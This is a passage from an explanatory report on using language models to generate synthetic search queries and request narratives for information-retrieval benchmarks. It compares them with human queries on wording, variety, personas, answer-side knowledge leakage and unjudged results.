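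The judges also saw the synthetic narratives only after GPT-5 had rewritten them in the 2006 style. GPT-5 was given two human narratives as models and was allowed to drop information. For example, "I want a thorough understanding of what makes up a community" became "The analyst is interested in definitions of 'community'". Some rewriting was necessary, because the judges could otherwise have sorted the texts by looking for the word "I". But the 44% is therefore a result for GPT-5's imitation of assessors' prose, and nobody has shown that the benchmark's own first-person narratives would do as well. Even the rewritten texts differed from the human ones by about 0.8 standard deviations in sentence count and reading grade, and by 2.0 in connectors.

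Whether synthetic text passes as human also depends on who judges it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such people are accurate at spotting model-written text, and that they look for signs such as flawless grammar and predictable sentence patterns. Upadhyay and colleagues' three judges often took synthetic narratives for human because of their coherent structure and organised flow, which are closer to what experienced readers associate with a model. The paper doesn't report how much these judges used language models. A more informative test would ask frequent users of AI assistants to judge the original first-person narratives alongside long requests that people had typed to such assistants.

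### Four requests for forgotten things

The TREC 2025 tip-of-the-tongue track allows a more direct comparison, because Arguello and colleagues print one request from each of its sources. A forum user is looking for the film *Another Fine Mess*, and a NIST assessor is trying to name the actor Jerry O'Connell. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a request about a type of cloud, cirrostratus fibratus, and GPT-4o wrote one about a cheese called Metton. Much of the difference between the human and synthetic requests comes from the prompt, which gives the generator seven mandatory rules and seven optional ones.

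| Trait | Forum user; assessor | Llama; GPT-4o | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 words; 57 words | 188 words; 214 words | About 200 words |
| Setting | A clip on Facebook; TV commercials | Summers on a grandparents' farm; a stone cottage | A personal anecdote, with an unusual time or place (optional) |
| Sensory detail | "black and white"; none | "ethereal beauty"; "crackling fire" | Vivid but ambiguous details (required) |
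| People named | Charlie Chaplin; Whoopi Goldberg | None | No names of people, titles or brands (required) |
| Errors | "mayham", missing capitals; no capitals at all | No misspellings | A conversational tone (required), but no errors |
| Ending | A plea for help and thanks; no plea | Appeals to other readers | An invitation to help (optional) |

Length alone doesn't distinguish the synthetic requests from real ones. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) cites an average of 156 words for forum requests about forgotten books. The assessor was also writing to a target length. The request runs to just under 300 characters, about where the progress bar turned green, and its last sentence returns to the TV commercials without adding much. He et al. had chosen that target after looking at the lengths of forum posts.

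The texts also differ in what they express doubt about. The forum user is unsure about particular facts: the costume was "a horse or mule", and the people being kicked were "probably guards". The assessor has seen the actor in commercials "for casinos maybe". The narrator in Llama's text is also unsure of a fact, and only thinks the clouds were connected to larger formations. But the most obvious hedge in GPT-4o's text, "Maybe I'm just romanticizing it", is about the mood rather than the facts, and the narrator claims to "distinctly remember" sitting in the cottage. Both synthetic texts satisfy the rule requiring expressions of uncertainty, but only doubt about a fact can help a search system identify details that may be wrong.

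The ban on names has a more serious effect, because both human writers use a name they remember to narrow the search for one they have forgotten. One compares the film to Chaplin's, and the other rules out Whoopi Goldberg's talk show. The prompt also requires the generator to describe components indirectly, which is presumably why GPT-4o refers to "that pungent bulb that gives dishes a real bite". Someone who remembers that a dish contained garlic would type "garlic". The prompt even specifies that the post should be hard for people and search engines to solve, whereas someone posting on a forum wants it to be easy.

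Other rules seem designed to stop the model from repeating itself, but they also exclude things people write. The prompt discourages references such as "on TV", yet the assessor's request depends on having seen the actor in TV commercials. An earlier prompt for landmarks and people, printed in He and colleagues' paper, banned openings such as "So, there's this" and "I remember". The 2025 prompt has no such rule, and both synthetic samples open with the narrator remembering or trying to. The assessor begins "so this guy is an actor", which is close to the banned "So, there's this".

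Four examples can show how a rule affects a text, but they are too few to show how common each trait is. The topics also differ, and the lower-case typing may be one person's habit, since only seven people took part in He and colleagues' elicitation study.

He et al. measured larger sets of film requests, sorting their sentences into eight types such as plot, context, uncertainty and opinion. The Earth Mover's Distance between forum posts and GPT-4o's requests was 0.026 with the best prompt, about the same as the 0.029 between assessors' requests and a different set of forum posts. GPT-4o therefore used roughly the same mix of sentence types as the forum posts. But the measure doesn't cover spelling or punctuation, and it puts all uncertainty in one category, regardless of what the user is unsure about.

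A prompt with six example requests instead of rules came almost as close, at 0.028 to 0.030. He et al. still preferred rules, because the requests they produced gave rankings of search systems that agreed better with those from forum posts. A prompt chosen for matching rankings may not produce the most natural text.

### Typing errors, fragments and missing context

Language models leave out mistakes unless asked to include them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the models' training as assistants, which rewards complete, well-structured answers without grammatical errors. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customers, reports that 93.8–98.8% of samples from Gemini and Doubao models lacked human imperfections such as typos, fillers and unfinished sentences, compared with 3.0% for a model trained to imitate users.

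Real queries are often fragments. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that students' queries were often a single phrase, and *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that only 21.0% of real queries to a Danish system were well-formed sentences. When *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026) added users' typical writing errors to product searches, retrieval performance fell.

An obvious remedy is to prompt the model to make errors, but it is easy to ask for too many. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt for a careless typist that asks for typos in about one word in five, such as "teh" for "the". At that rate, the forum user's 80 words would contain 16 typos. They contain one misspelling, "mayham", which looks like an attempt to spell the word by sound rather than a typing slip.

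Models asked to add errors or hesitations may also miss the requested rate. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) found that models simulating speech produced fewer hesitations than requested and clustered them at the start of a turn. Inserting hesitations with a fixed algorithm gave better control. For written text, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes running a grammar checker over real and simulated messages and comparing the number of errors, which would at least show how many to add.

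Missing context is harder to imitate, because the generator has to leave out information it has been given. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and shop customers. The models tended to give complete information at the start, while people revealed it gradually. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, which also covered tone and reactions to mistakes, the best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another. Those models are now at least a generation old, but Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were not reliably better at imitating users.

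Simulated customers are also too polite. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns, compared with 19.9% of human turns. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real customers' vocabulary centred on problems, with frequent words such as "Refund", "Fake" and "Broken".

These studies concern conversations, where a user can supply a missing detail later. A search query may be the only message the system gets, so an omission could matter more. The prompt for the TREC narratives calls for completeness, which rules out many omissions.

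Training a model on real conversations seems to make it imitate users better than prompting does. Naous and colleagues trained a model to write the user's side of conversations with ChatGPT. On a separate collection of conversations, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an ordinary assistant model of the same size. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when the trained model did. The training used 343,951 real conversations, so this approach is of little use where real text is scarce.

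## How much of the variation between users is lost

Synthetic queries can each read naturally and still, as a set, leave out most of the ways people search. Cyclists with the same noisy brakes word their searches differently. People also have habits that persist across topics. A mechanic uses workshop terms whatever the problem is, and someone who types full questions about brakes probably does the same when looking for a soup recipe. People also search for different things, though much of the demand falls on a few popular topics.

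A query set can vary in its wordings, in the kinds of people they represent and in the needs it covers, and it can vary a lot in one of these ways and very little in another. The MS MARCO test queries cover many needs, with one wording for each. A generator that writes a hundred versions of the brake query produces many wordings of a single need, and if all hundred sound like the same well-read adult, they represent hardly any variety of people.

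### One need, dozens of wordings

The UQV100 collection shows how much wording varies when the information need stays fixed. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) wrote backstories for 100 topics from TREC's 2013 and 2014 web search tasks and asked 263 crowd workers what queries they would type. The workers supplied 10,835 queries, of which 5,764 were different after the researchers corrected the spelling and standardized the formatting, an average of nearly 58 per need.

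Some of these queries differ only in small words and word endings. In *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations*, Benham, Mackenzie and colleagues (2018) removed common words and reduced the rest to their stems. This still left 4,175 different queries, about 42 per information need. Most of the variation is therefore in words that a keyword search would treat as different.

Test collections usually leave out variation between users on purpose. In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues explain that this lets researchers compare systems statistically with fewer resources, and they ask whether the results still apply to real use.

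Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, summarise earlier evidence that query wording affects retrieval results. Culpepper and colleagues found in 2021 that changing the wording affected the quality of results substantially more than changing the ranking model did. Penha and colleagues found in 2022 that rewording queries reduced the effectiveness of neural systems by 20% on average. Wording also affects which documents get labels. Moffat, Scholer and colleagues, in *Pooled Evaluation Over Query Variations*, found that users are "as diverse as systems" in the documents they bring into a pool.

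Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, had GPT-4 reword one query about antibiotics and scored each version by nDCG@10 on BM25 and on ANCE, a dense retrieval system.

| Query | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase: "What to do when antibiotics make you queasy" | 0.35 | 0.50 |
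| As a scientist: "Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use" | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| As a child: "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" | 0.19 | 0.10 |

On the original query, switching from BM25 to ANCE gains 0.12. With ANCE, switching from the child's wording to the scientist's gains 0.41. The order of the two systems also reverses on the child's version, where BM25 beats ANCE.

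### Why repeated sampling narrows the output

A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the draw. If the model gives word w the probability p(w), the adjusted probability is

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate words v. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Below 1 the likeliest words gain at the expense of the others, and close to 0 the model picks its favourite every time.

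Suppose a model describing the brake problem gives "squeal" a probability of 0.90, "noise" 0.09 and "screech" 0.01. In a hundred draws, "squeal" will appear about 90 times at a temperature of 1 and about 99 times at a temperature of 0.5. If 30 out of a hundred real cyclists type "noise", both sets of draws are more uniform than the real queries.

One model could in principle reproduce the mix of wording in a whole population, if its probabilities matched the shares of people who use each word. But developers tune assistants to give answers that people rate highly, which tends to move probability towards a few wordings. Sampling again doesn't help much, because every draw comes from the same probabilities, whereas different crowd workers have different habits.

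Most studies of longer texts also find that variation is lost. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey paper on collecting data from people, cites several that found a smaller range of vocabulary in model-written text, and others in which people who wrote with a model's help became more alike. But the evidence on vocabulary conflicts. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four GPT models with human writers and found more lexical diversity in the models' texts.

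In a query set, differences between texts matter more than the range of words within each one, because a hundred essays can each use a large vocabulary and still all use the same words. How models compare with people also depends on which human text is used. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), models' next lines in a conversation were more varied in vocabulary and meaning than people's, but the human conversations were scripts for learners of English.

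### GPT-3.5 against the crowd workers

In the first test of model-written query variants, Alaofi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the UQV100 backstories. The prompt included guidance on how many queries people write and how long they are, plus one backstory with its human queries as an example. Without the example, the model wrote long variants that resembled full questions. The researchers ran the human and model-written queries through BM25 and pooled the top ten results for each query. The figures exclude the backstory used as the example.

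| | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5, T = 0 | GPT-3.5, T = 0.5 | GPT-3.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in total | 10,726 | 4,803 | 3,061 | 2,725 |
| Different queries per need | 57 | 37 | 30 | 27 |
| Documents in the pool, per need | 191 | 94 | 94 | 105 |
| Share of the pool with no relevance label | 13% | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| nDCG@10 | 0.274 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.240 |

The human queries retrieved almost twice as many documents as the model-written ones, partly because there were more human queries. But the human pool also grew more per added variant.

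GPT-3.5 reproduced few of the workers' queries exactly, with coverage starting at 10.3%. Ignoring punctuation, word endings, small words and word order raised the best figure to 18.7%. Half of the crowd workers would also miss many of the other half's queries, and it is hard to say how bad 18.7% is without a figure for that.

The results for relevant documents are more encouraging. At T = 1, 43.7% of the relevant documents that either query set retrieved in its top ten results were retrieved by both. For the top 100, the share was 71.1%. Alaofi and colleagues concluded that synthetic variants might replace human ones for building pools. To reach the higher overlap, however, assessors would have to label the top 100 results for every variant instead of the top ten.

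These overlaps also depend on labels from a pool that Bailey and colleagues had built with the human queries. A relevant document that only GPT-3.5's queries found would usually have no label, so it couldn't count as relevant. About a third of the documents in the model's pool had no label. The missing labels also lower the model's nDCG, so the human queries' lead may be smaller than the table shows.

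### Eight models and five techniques

*A Comparative Analysis of Linguistic and Retrieval Diversity in LLM-Generated Search Queries* (Zendel, Al Lawati and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of models to generate queries from 12 backstories: GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llama models and three Mistral models. It compared these queries with two sets of human queries collected five years apart.

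Two of the researchers' five techniques tested plain repeated sampling. The prompt asked for the first query an English-speaking searcher would use for each backstory, and they ran it 50 or 100 times, in four slightly different wordings. Rewording the prompt evidently didn't add enough variation, because they excluded these queries from the main analysis for their "limited lexical diversity" and because they differed substantially from human ones.

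The techniques they kept explicitly request variety. One prompt requests 100 queries from "a diverse group of users", averaging five words each, and some versions request between 19 and 101, the lowest and highest numbers of different queries for any UQV100 need. Another requests 500 queries for a single backstory. A long list probably helps because the model's earlier queries are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The remaining technique varies the searcher's skills, knowledge of the topic and type of query.

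The queries from these prompts were diverse, but their patterns still differed from those of human queries, according to *Sara Allawati presents research on LLM query generation at CIKM* (2025), an account by the ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre where several of the researchers work. The researchers recommend using such queries with caution. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the size of the difference may have changed.

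### More varied, and still no substitute

The GPT-3.5 figures help explain how generated queries can be varied and still be poor substitutes for human ones. At T = 1, nearly all of the model's queries were distinct (2,719 of 2,725), compared with about half of the crowd workers' (5,681 of 10,726). Yet the model's queries retrieved fewer documents, and its result lists for different wordings of the same need were more alike than the workers' were.

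One reason is that a sentence can change its grammar without changing the words that matter to a search system. These invented queries illustrate the difference:

| Different grammar, same search terms | Similar grammar, different search terms |
|---|---|
| why do my disc brakes squeal | noisy bike brakes |
| what makes disc brakes squeal | bicycle rotor screech |
| reasons for squealing disc brakes | loud cycle stopping |

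The left column would score as more varied on a measure of syntax. But keyword search drops small words and word endings, so it would treat those three queries almost identically, while it would return three quite different sets of pages for the right column.

Repeated queries also show which wordings are common. If thirty workers type the same query, a benchmark that represents users should give it thirty times the weight of a query that one worker typed. A list without repeated queries gives the most common wording the same weight as the oddest. Some of the odd queries may even contain terms that a searcher could learn only from the answer.

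Similar average performance doesn't rule out such differences. In *A comparative analysis of human and automatic query variants*, Liu, Craswell and colleagues took variants from Bing's click records, which link queries through the pages people clicked. These variants could match human ones in effectiveness but differed appreciably in other ways, including how similar they were to one another.

### Higher temperature and more generators

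Raising the temperature is the easiest way to add variety. In the brake example, T = 2 changes the probabilities of "squeal", "noise" and "screech" to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This brings the probability of "squeal" much closer to the share of cyclists who type it, 70 in a hundred, but only by coincidence, because the formula contains no information about cyclists. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities for every choice of word, including those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as "brakes".

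The GPT-3.5 experiment suggests that raising the temperature helps only a little. Going from T = 0 to T = 1 enlarged the pool from 94 documents to 105, still far short of 191, and coverage of human queries was best at T = 0.5. Very low temperatures seem worth avoiding. Alaofi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's output varied much less at lower temperatures and often got stuck in repetitive sequences of words, so they used T = 1.

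Using several generators helps only if their habits differ in useful ways. GPT-4.1's and Gemini's drafts of the TREC narratives both had more connectors than the human texts, so any mixture of the two would still have too many. The organisers had the models rephrase each other's work, which removes some of the difference that made a second model worth using.

Neither method provides information about who is searching. A benchmark builder who wants to know whether a system works for older people or people searching in a second language has to link the wording of a query to the person searching.

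### Which traits change the query

In *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested that connection in a laboratory with 64 people. There were eight people for each combination of age (18 to 42, or 50 and over), gender (men or women) and language (only English, or English and another language).

All participants did the same six tasks from UQV100, which included finding a chicken soup recipe, learning how to recycle a car battery and looking for reviews of *Les Misérables*. Each task's backstory appeared as an image so that nobody could copy its text. Participants wrote their first query in a questionnaire, without a search engine's suggestions, then searched on Google and later explained their choices in an interview. This produced 384 first queries.

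Age had the most consistent effect. Older participants wrote longer queries with more punctuation and more words that were not in the backstory. Interviews may explain this, since older people described planning their criteria in advance, while younger people more often left the search engine to work out what they meant. Men also wrote longer queries than women and added more new words. Multilingual participants asked more questions, while those who spoke only English added more new words and punctuation.

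The task affected the queries at least as much as the person did. People wrote longer queries when the backstory was longer or the task was more demanding. A synthetic set that matches the real mix of users could therefore still get the wording of queries wrong if its mix of tasks is unrealistic.

The study reports which differences were statistically significant but gives little information about their size. It tested 28 measures against three personal traits, and 36 of the 84 comparisons reached significance, compared with about four expected by chance. However, the tests did not account for each person supplying six related queries, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

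### Personas and stereotypes

A persona is a description of an imaginary user that goes into the prompt. In a 2025 study, Alaofi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six detailed personas, such as Anne the retired nurse, and eight broader groups, such as seniors, novices and non-native speakers. For each persona and group, GPT-4 reworded each of 129 queries from TREC's 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks three times.

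The profiles did add variety. On average, queries for every profile except the non-native speaker shared fewer words with the original than GPT-4's rewordings without a profile did.

But the model may just be writing what it associates with a label. To check the results, the researchers showed crowd workers a sample of the queries and asked which of two profiles was more likely to describe the writer of each one. A query counted as correct only if both annotators picked the right profile or called the two equally likely. Accuracy ranged from 0.55 for one persona to 1.00 for voice search, compared with 0.44 for guessing.

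This test cannot detect a stereotype that GPT-4 and the annotators share. The annotators were native English speakers, for example, so the queries for non-native speakers had to match a native speaker's idea of how such people write. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether assessors agreed with the profiles, not whether the queries resembled those of real users. They also warn that using the method to model what people search for could reinforce harmful stereotypes.

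In some of the queries, the persona changed what the user wanted as well as how they asked for it. For Ahmed, a journalist, "How much money do I need in Bangkok" became "budget for a work trip to Bangkok for a reporter". A real reporter has little reason to mention the job, and a work trip is a different need from the original. Anne, who prefers voice search, asked for an "audio explanation" of a book.

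Researchers disagree about how some groups of users write. Alaofi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sanchiz and colleagues in which older adults took more words from the problem statement and added fewer of their own, but Abu Onq and colleagues found the reverse. If a prompt specifies only "a senior", the model's text could follow either pattern, and the benchmark builder may never learn which.

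The profiles affected systems' scores much more than their rankings. Across 15 search systems, the average tau between rankings for different profiles was between 0.69 and 0.77, so roughly one pair of systems in seven changed order. But no pair had statistically significant differences in opposite directions under two profiles. Scores were markedly lower for child, novice and non-native queries. Leaving these users out of a benchmark would make a system's score too high more often than it would change which system wins.

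The low score for the child group probably comes largely from misspellings, which the prompt for that group asked for. The rankings may also have been stable because none of the 15 systems was designed to handle varied wording. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2025) significantly improved a traditional system's results for low-quality queries by merging results from several model-written versions of each query. A benchmark without low-quality queries would show little of this improvement.

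### Profiles drawn from real behaviour

Abu Onq and colleagues tried using evidence about each participant in place of the label. A language model read what the person had said and done, then scored them from 0 to 1 on six traits, such as willingness to make an effort and reliance on the search engine's suggestions. The researchers then prompted a model with this profile to write queries for tasks they had not used to build it.

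The study used two measures to compare the synthetic queries with the same person's real ones. The first was similarity of meaning, where higher is better. The second, where lower is better, was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the kinds of new words in the two sets, such as abbreviations or added constraints.

| What the simulator knew about the person | Similarity of meaning | Divergence in kinds of new words |
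|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Age, gender and languages | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Interview | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Interview plus age, gender and languages | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The interviews helped far more than the demographic details, which fits the objection to personas that contain little besides demographics. But the size of the gain is doubtful. The researchers interviewed people after all six tasks and asked why they had used particular words, so a transcript could contain words from the queries that the simulator had to predict. Abu Onq and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak and call the comparison a "sanity check".

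The score of 0.11 without a profile is also surprisingly low, and a weak baseline would make every profile look better. The simulator still had the backstory, and two queries about the same chicken soup recipe should be fairly close in meaning no matter who writes them.

A high similarity score also does not show that the differences between people were preserved. A simulator that wrote the same typical query for everyone could be fairly close to each person's real query. A stronger test would check whether each synthetic query is closer to its own person's query than to those of the other 63 people. Collecting the evidence also takes time. Each participant spent 45 to 60 minutes in the laboratory, and that session also produced six real queries. The profiles would justify that time mainly by predicting what the same people would type for needs they had not been asked about.

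## When the generator knows the answer

The cyclist with squealing brakes could not have typed [how to remove road film from disc brake rotor and re-bed pads], because "road film" and "re-bed" are part of what the search was supposed to turn up. Such terms are answer-side knowledge, meaning content in a query that the user could have learned only from the document they are looking for. A query containing it can read naturally, but it already uses the document's terms, so it doesn't test how well a system handles the common case where the searcher's words differ from the document's.

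### Unusual words and leaked answers

An unusual word doesn't prove a leak, because people type unusual words too. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a UQV100 topic about a friend worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow outbreak. Someone given that backstory might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The friend would learn by searching that variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is the human form of the illness and that prions are the proteins that cause it. No crowd worker used such biomedical terms.

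The word "affect" is also rare, used by fewer than 2% of the workers, but people can think of it without reading about the disease. Measures of word overlap or diversity count both "affect" and "prion" as departures from the typical query. Which words a searcher could think of without that reading also depends on the searcher. A vet probably knows what a prion is, but Ma and colleagues assume the searcher is a member of the general public.

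### How the answer gets in

The obvious way to generate a query is to show the generator the target document. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) contains 55,352 queries about patents for products such as coatings and cosmetics. Claude Sonnet 4 read three passages at a time and wrote a question answerable from only one of them. The question could therefore draw on what that passage contained and how it differed from similar passages, which a searcher has no way of knowing.

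To see how much the shared vocabulary mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o reword 1,500 of the queries until they shared far fewer words with their source passages. The share of each query's vocabulary found in its passage, weighted toward rare words, fell from 0.69 to 0.26.

| System | nDCG@10, original queries | nDCG@10, reworded queries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.085 | −77% |
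| Qwen3-Embed, a dense model, as released | 0.238 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Qwen3-Embed, after training on FormBench | 0.415 | 0.216 | −48% |

BM25 easily beats the untrained dense model on the original queries and loses to it on the reworded ones. It is unclear which result is closer to the truth. Chemists use much of the same vocabulary as patents, so the word overlap in the original queries may be more realistic than the reduced overlap in the reworded ones. Venugopal and colleagues did not check whether the reworded queries kept their meaning, so some of BM25's loss may come from queries that became vaguer.

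The generator may also have learned about the subject in training, and withholding a document doesn't remove that knowledge. A model trained on text about mad cow disease, for example, can bring up prions without being shown a document. How much models have learned varies widely by subject. In *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the queries from a document-search benchmark without the documents. At least one model correctly answered 86.5% of the queries about computer science textbooks, but only 30.0% of those about French companies' annual reports.

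### Sorting concepts by origin

Ma and colleagues measured this second route on all 100 UQV100 topics. They generated 77,004 queries using five prompts and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Of the three prompts that supplied only the backstory, one was plain, one asked the model to write as an expert, and a "boundary" prompt told it to avoid concepts that the backstory didn't support. The other two deliberately leaked information, one through excerpts from relevant documents and the other through the ten most distinctive terms in them, to check that the measure would respond to a known leak.

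A program then split each query into concepts, mostly single words and common word pairs, and put each concept in the first group whose rule it met. The examples below show a plausible sorting of words from the mad cow topic.

| Group | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backstory | Appears in the backstory | disease, symptoms |
| Common among people | At least 10% of the topic's workers used it | cow |
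| Rare among people | Some workers used it, but under 10% | affect |
| Generic | Too common to tell documents apart | guidance |
| Candidate answer-side | No worker used it, but it is prominent in the relevant documents | prion, variant, Creutzfeldt-Jakob |
| Unassigned | Fits none of the rules above | NHS, classic |

To count as prominent, a concept had to be among the 200 most distinctive terms in the topic's relevant documents and appear in at least two of them. The intrusion rate of a query is

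intrusion rate = candidate answer-side concepts / all concepts that are not generic

Sorted this way, the model's mad cow query has seven non-generic concepts: disease, symptoms, NHS, classic, prion, variant and Creutzfeldt-Jakob. The program flags the last three, so the rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Adding seven non-generic concepts that the program doesn't flag would halve the rate, even though the query would still contain the same three leaks. Ma and colleagues therefore also report how many queries contain at least one flagged concept.

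Across all prompts, including those designed to leak, the program flagged 7.40% of non-generic concepts and found at least one in 97 of the 100 topics. The rate was 6.84% with the plain prompt, 8.02% when the model saw excerpts, and 10.16% when it saw the distinctive terms. The measure rises with known leaks, but it already reaches two-thirds of its highest rate when the model has seen no document.

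The rate needs to be read alongside the share of queries that contain a flagged concept. The expert prompt's rate was only 5.60%, but 41.5% of its queries contained a flagged concept, compared with 33.5% for the plain prompt. Its queries were longer, so the flagged concepts made up a smaller share of each one.

The topic explained about 67% of the variation in average intrusion rates, while the model and the prompt each explained less than 1%. Newer models did not have lower rates. GPT-5.4 put a flagged concept in 37.4% of its queries, compared with 28.1% for GPT-4.1. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models draw more on their stored knowledge. But the small GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate, 38.4%, so capability can't fully explain the differences.

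### What the human check confirmed

Three people reviewed 220 of the flagged concepts alongside the backstory and query, and judged where a typical user could have got each concept. They judged that 45.5% would have required research, which is below the 50% minimum the researchers had set in advance. Including concepts that a user might know from personal experience raises the figure to 68.2%. Most of the rest were common knowledge, and some came from the backstory. For example, the program flagged "fistula treatment" although the backstory contained the two words separately.

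If those proportions held for the whole set, real leaks would make up roughly 3–5% of concepts instead of 7.40%. The intrusion rate also depends heavily on how many terms count as prominent. Using the ten most distinctive terms instead of 200 cut the average rate from 6.2% to 1.9%, although the boundary prompt still had a lower rate than the prompts designed to leak. The intrusion rate is therefore more useful for comparing prompts or topics than for counting leaks.

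Ma and colleagues argue that the strict figure is too narrow. They class 45.0% of the checked concepts as things a user could know but would more plausibly come across while browsing than type in a first query. They may be right, but the annotators judged only what people know. The only evidence about what people would type is that none of the workers on a topic used the concept, and a larger group might have.

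### A strong effect on some queries, a weak one overall

To find out whether the flagged concepts affect retrieval, the researchers deleted them from 14,755 queries and ran the shortened versions through three keyword-based systems. Average nDCG@10 fell by 0.066 (d = −0.47). Deleting the same number of other words did less damage, and the difference between the two kinds of deletion was d = −0.34. Replacing the flagged concepts with equally rare ones that workers had used recovered part of the loss. Queries with more flagged concepts also had more to lose:

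| Flagged concepts in the query | nDCG@10 before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| Two or more | 0.208 | 0.116 |

Yet across all queries, the intrusion rate explained less than 2% of the variation in scores beyond what the prompt and query length explained. The two results are compatible because deletion measures a change within one query, while this analysis compares queries that differ in many ways, including how hard their topics are.

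A rough calculation shows how variation between queries can hide an effect of this size. About 32% of the queries written from the backstory alone contained a flagged concept. Suppose the concept raises the score of each of these queries by 0.066, the other queries gain nothing, and scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance due to the gain is 0.32 × 0.68 × 0.066² ≈ 0.001, about 2% of the total variance of 0.04.

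Flagged concepts don't always help, either. When Ma and colleagues added one to each of 289 queries that had none, nDCG@10 fell slightly (d = −0.12). They chose the rarest flagged concept for each topic, which made this a harsh test, but the result shows that the effects can partly cancel out.

The leak explains little of the variation, but it could still be harmful. In the rough calculation, it raises the average score by 0.02, which could matter to a buyer with a fixed threshold. It could also change the order of systems if it helped keyword search more than dense search. The deletion test did not check for this because it covered only keyword-based systems.

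### Results that nobody judged

Missing relevance labels caused a much larger shift, because UQV100's labels mostly cover documents that the workers' queries found. The table shows the results with BM25.

| Queries | Judged share of the top ten | nDCG@10 | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.91 | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Model, boundary prompt | 0.74 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Model, plain prompt | 0.59 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
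| Model, expert prompt | 0.47 | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| Model, given ten terms from relevant documents | 0.59 | 0.182 | 0.244 |

With the expert prompt, more than half of the top ten results counted as irrelevant although nobody had read them. This can make a synthetic query look worse than it is. Suppose about a third of the top ten results are relevant for both a human query and a synthetic one. If assessors have judged nine of the human query's results but only six of the synthetic query's, they will have found about three relevant documents for the human query and two for the synthetic one. The measured precision will be 0.3 for the human query and 0.2 for the synthetic one, although the two did equally well.

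The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened. The model that wrote those queries was given the most distinctive words of the relevant documents, yet its queries scored lower on nDCG than the workers' queries. This would be surprising if most of the documents the model's queries retrieved had been labeled.

The last column supports the same conclusion. Bpref ignores unjudged documents and penalises a system only for ranking documents judged irrelevant above relevant ones. Every set of synthetic queries scores higher on bpref than the workers' queries. But when Ma and colleagues reordered BM25's results with a neural reranker, the workers' queries again scored higher, at 0.209 against 0.140–0.187. Switching to bpref therefore can't establish which queries are better.

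Someone has to judge the remaining documents to determine the true precision. Until then, a benchmark builder can at least report the range of possible values. In the invented example, the synthetic query has two known relevant results and four unjudged ones, so its true precision lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

Answer-side terms are one reason for the missing labels. Adding one flagged concept to a query that had none lowered the share of its top ten documents that had been judged from 0.66 to 0.58. The same leak can therefore raise a score by making the right documents easier to find, and lower it by bringing up documents nobody has judged. If the two errors are about equal, synthetic scores will match real ones by luck, and the match will disappear once someone completes the labels.

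### Telling the generator to ignore what it knows

The boundary prompt reduced the share of queries with a flagged concept from 33.5% to 20.7%. An instruction can stop a model from mentioning something it knows without stopping it from using that knowledge. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with simulated survey respondents in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*. They told five models to play people who had never heard of an item, such as psyllium husk, and paired each real item with an invented one, such as "Psyllyer humb".

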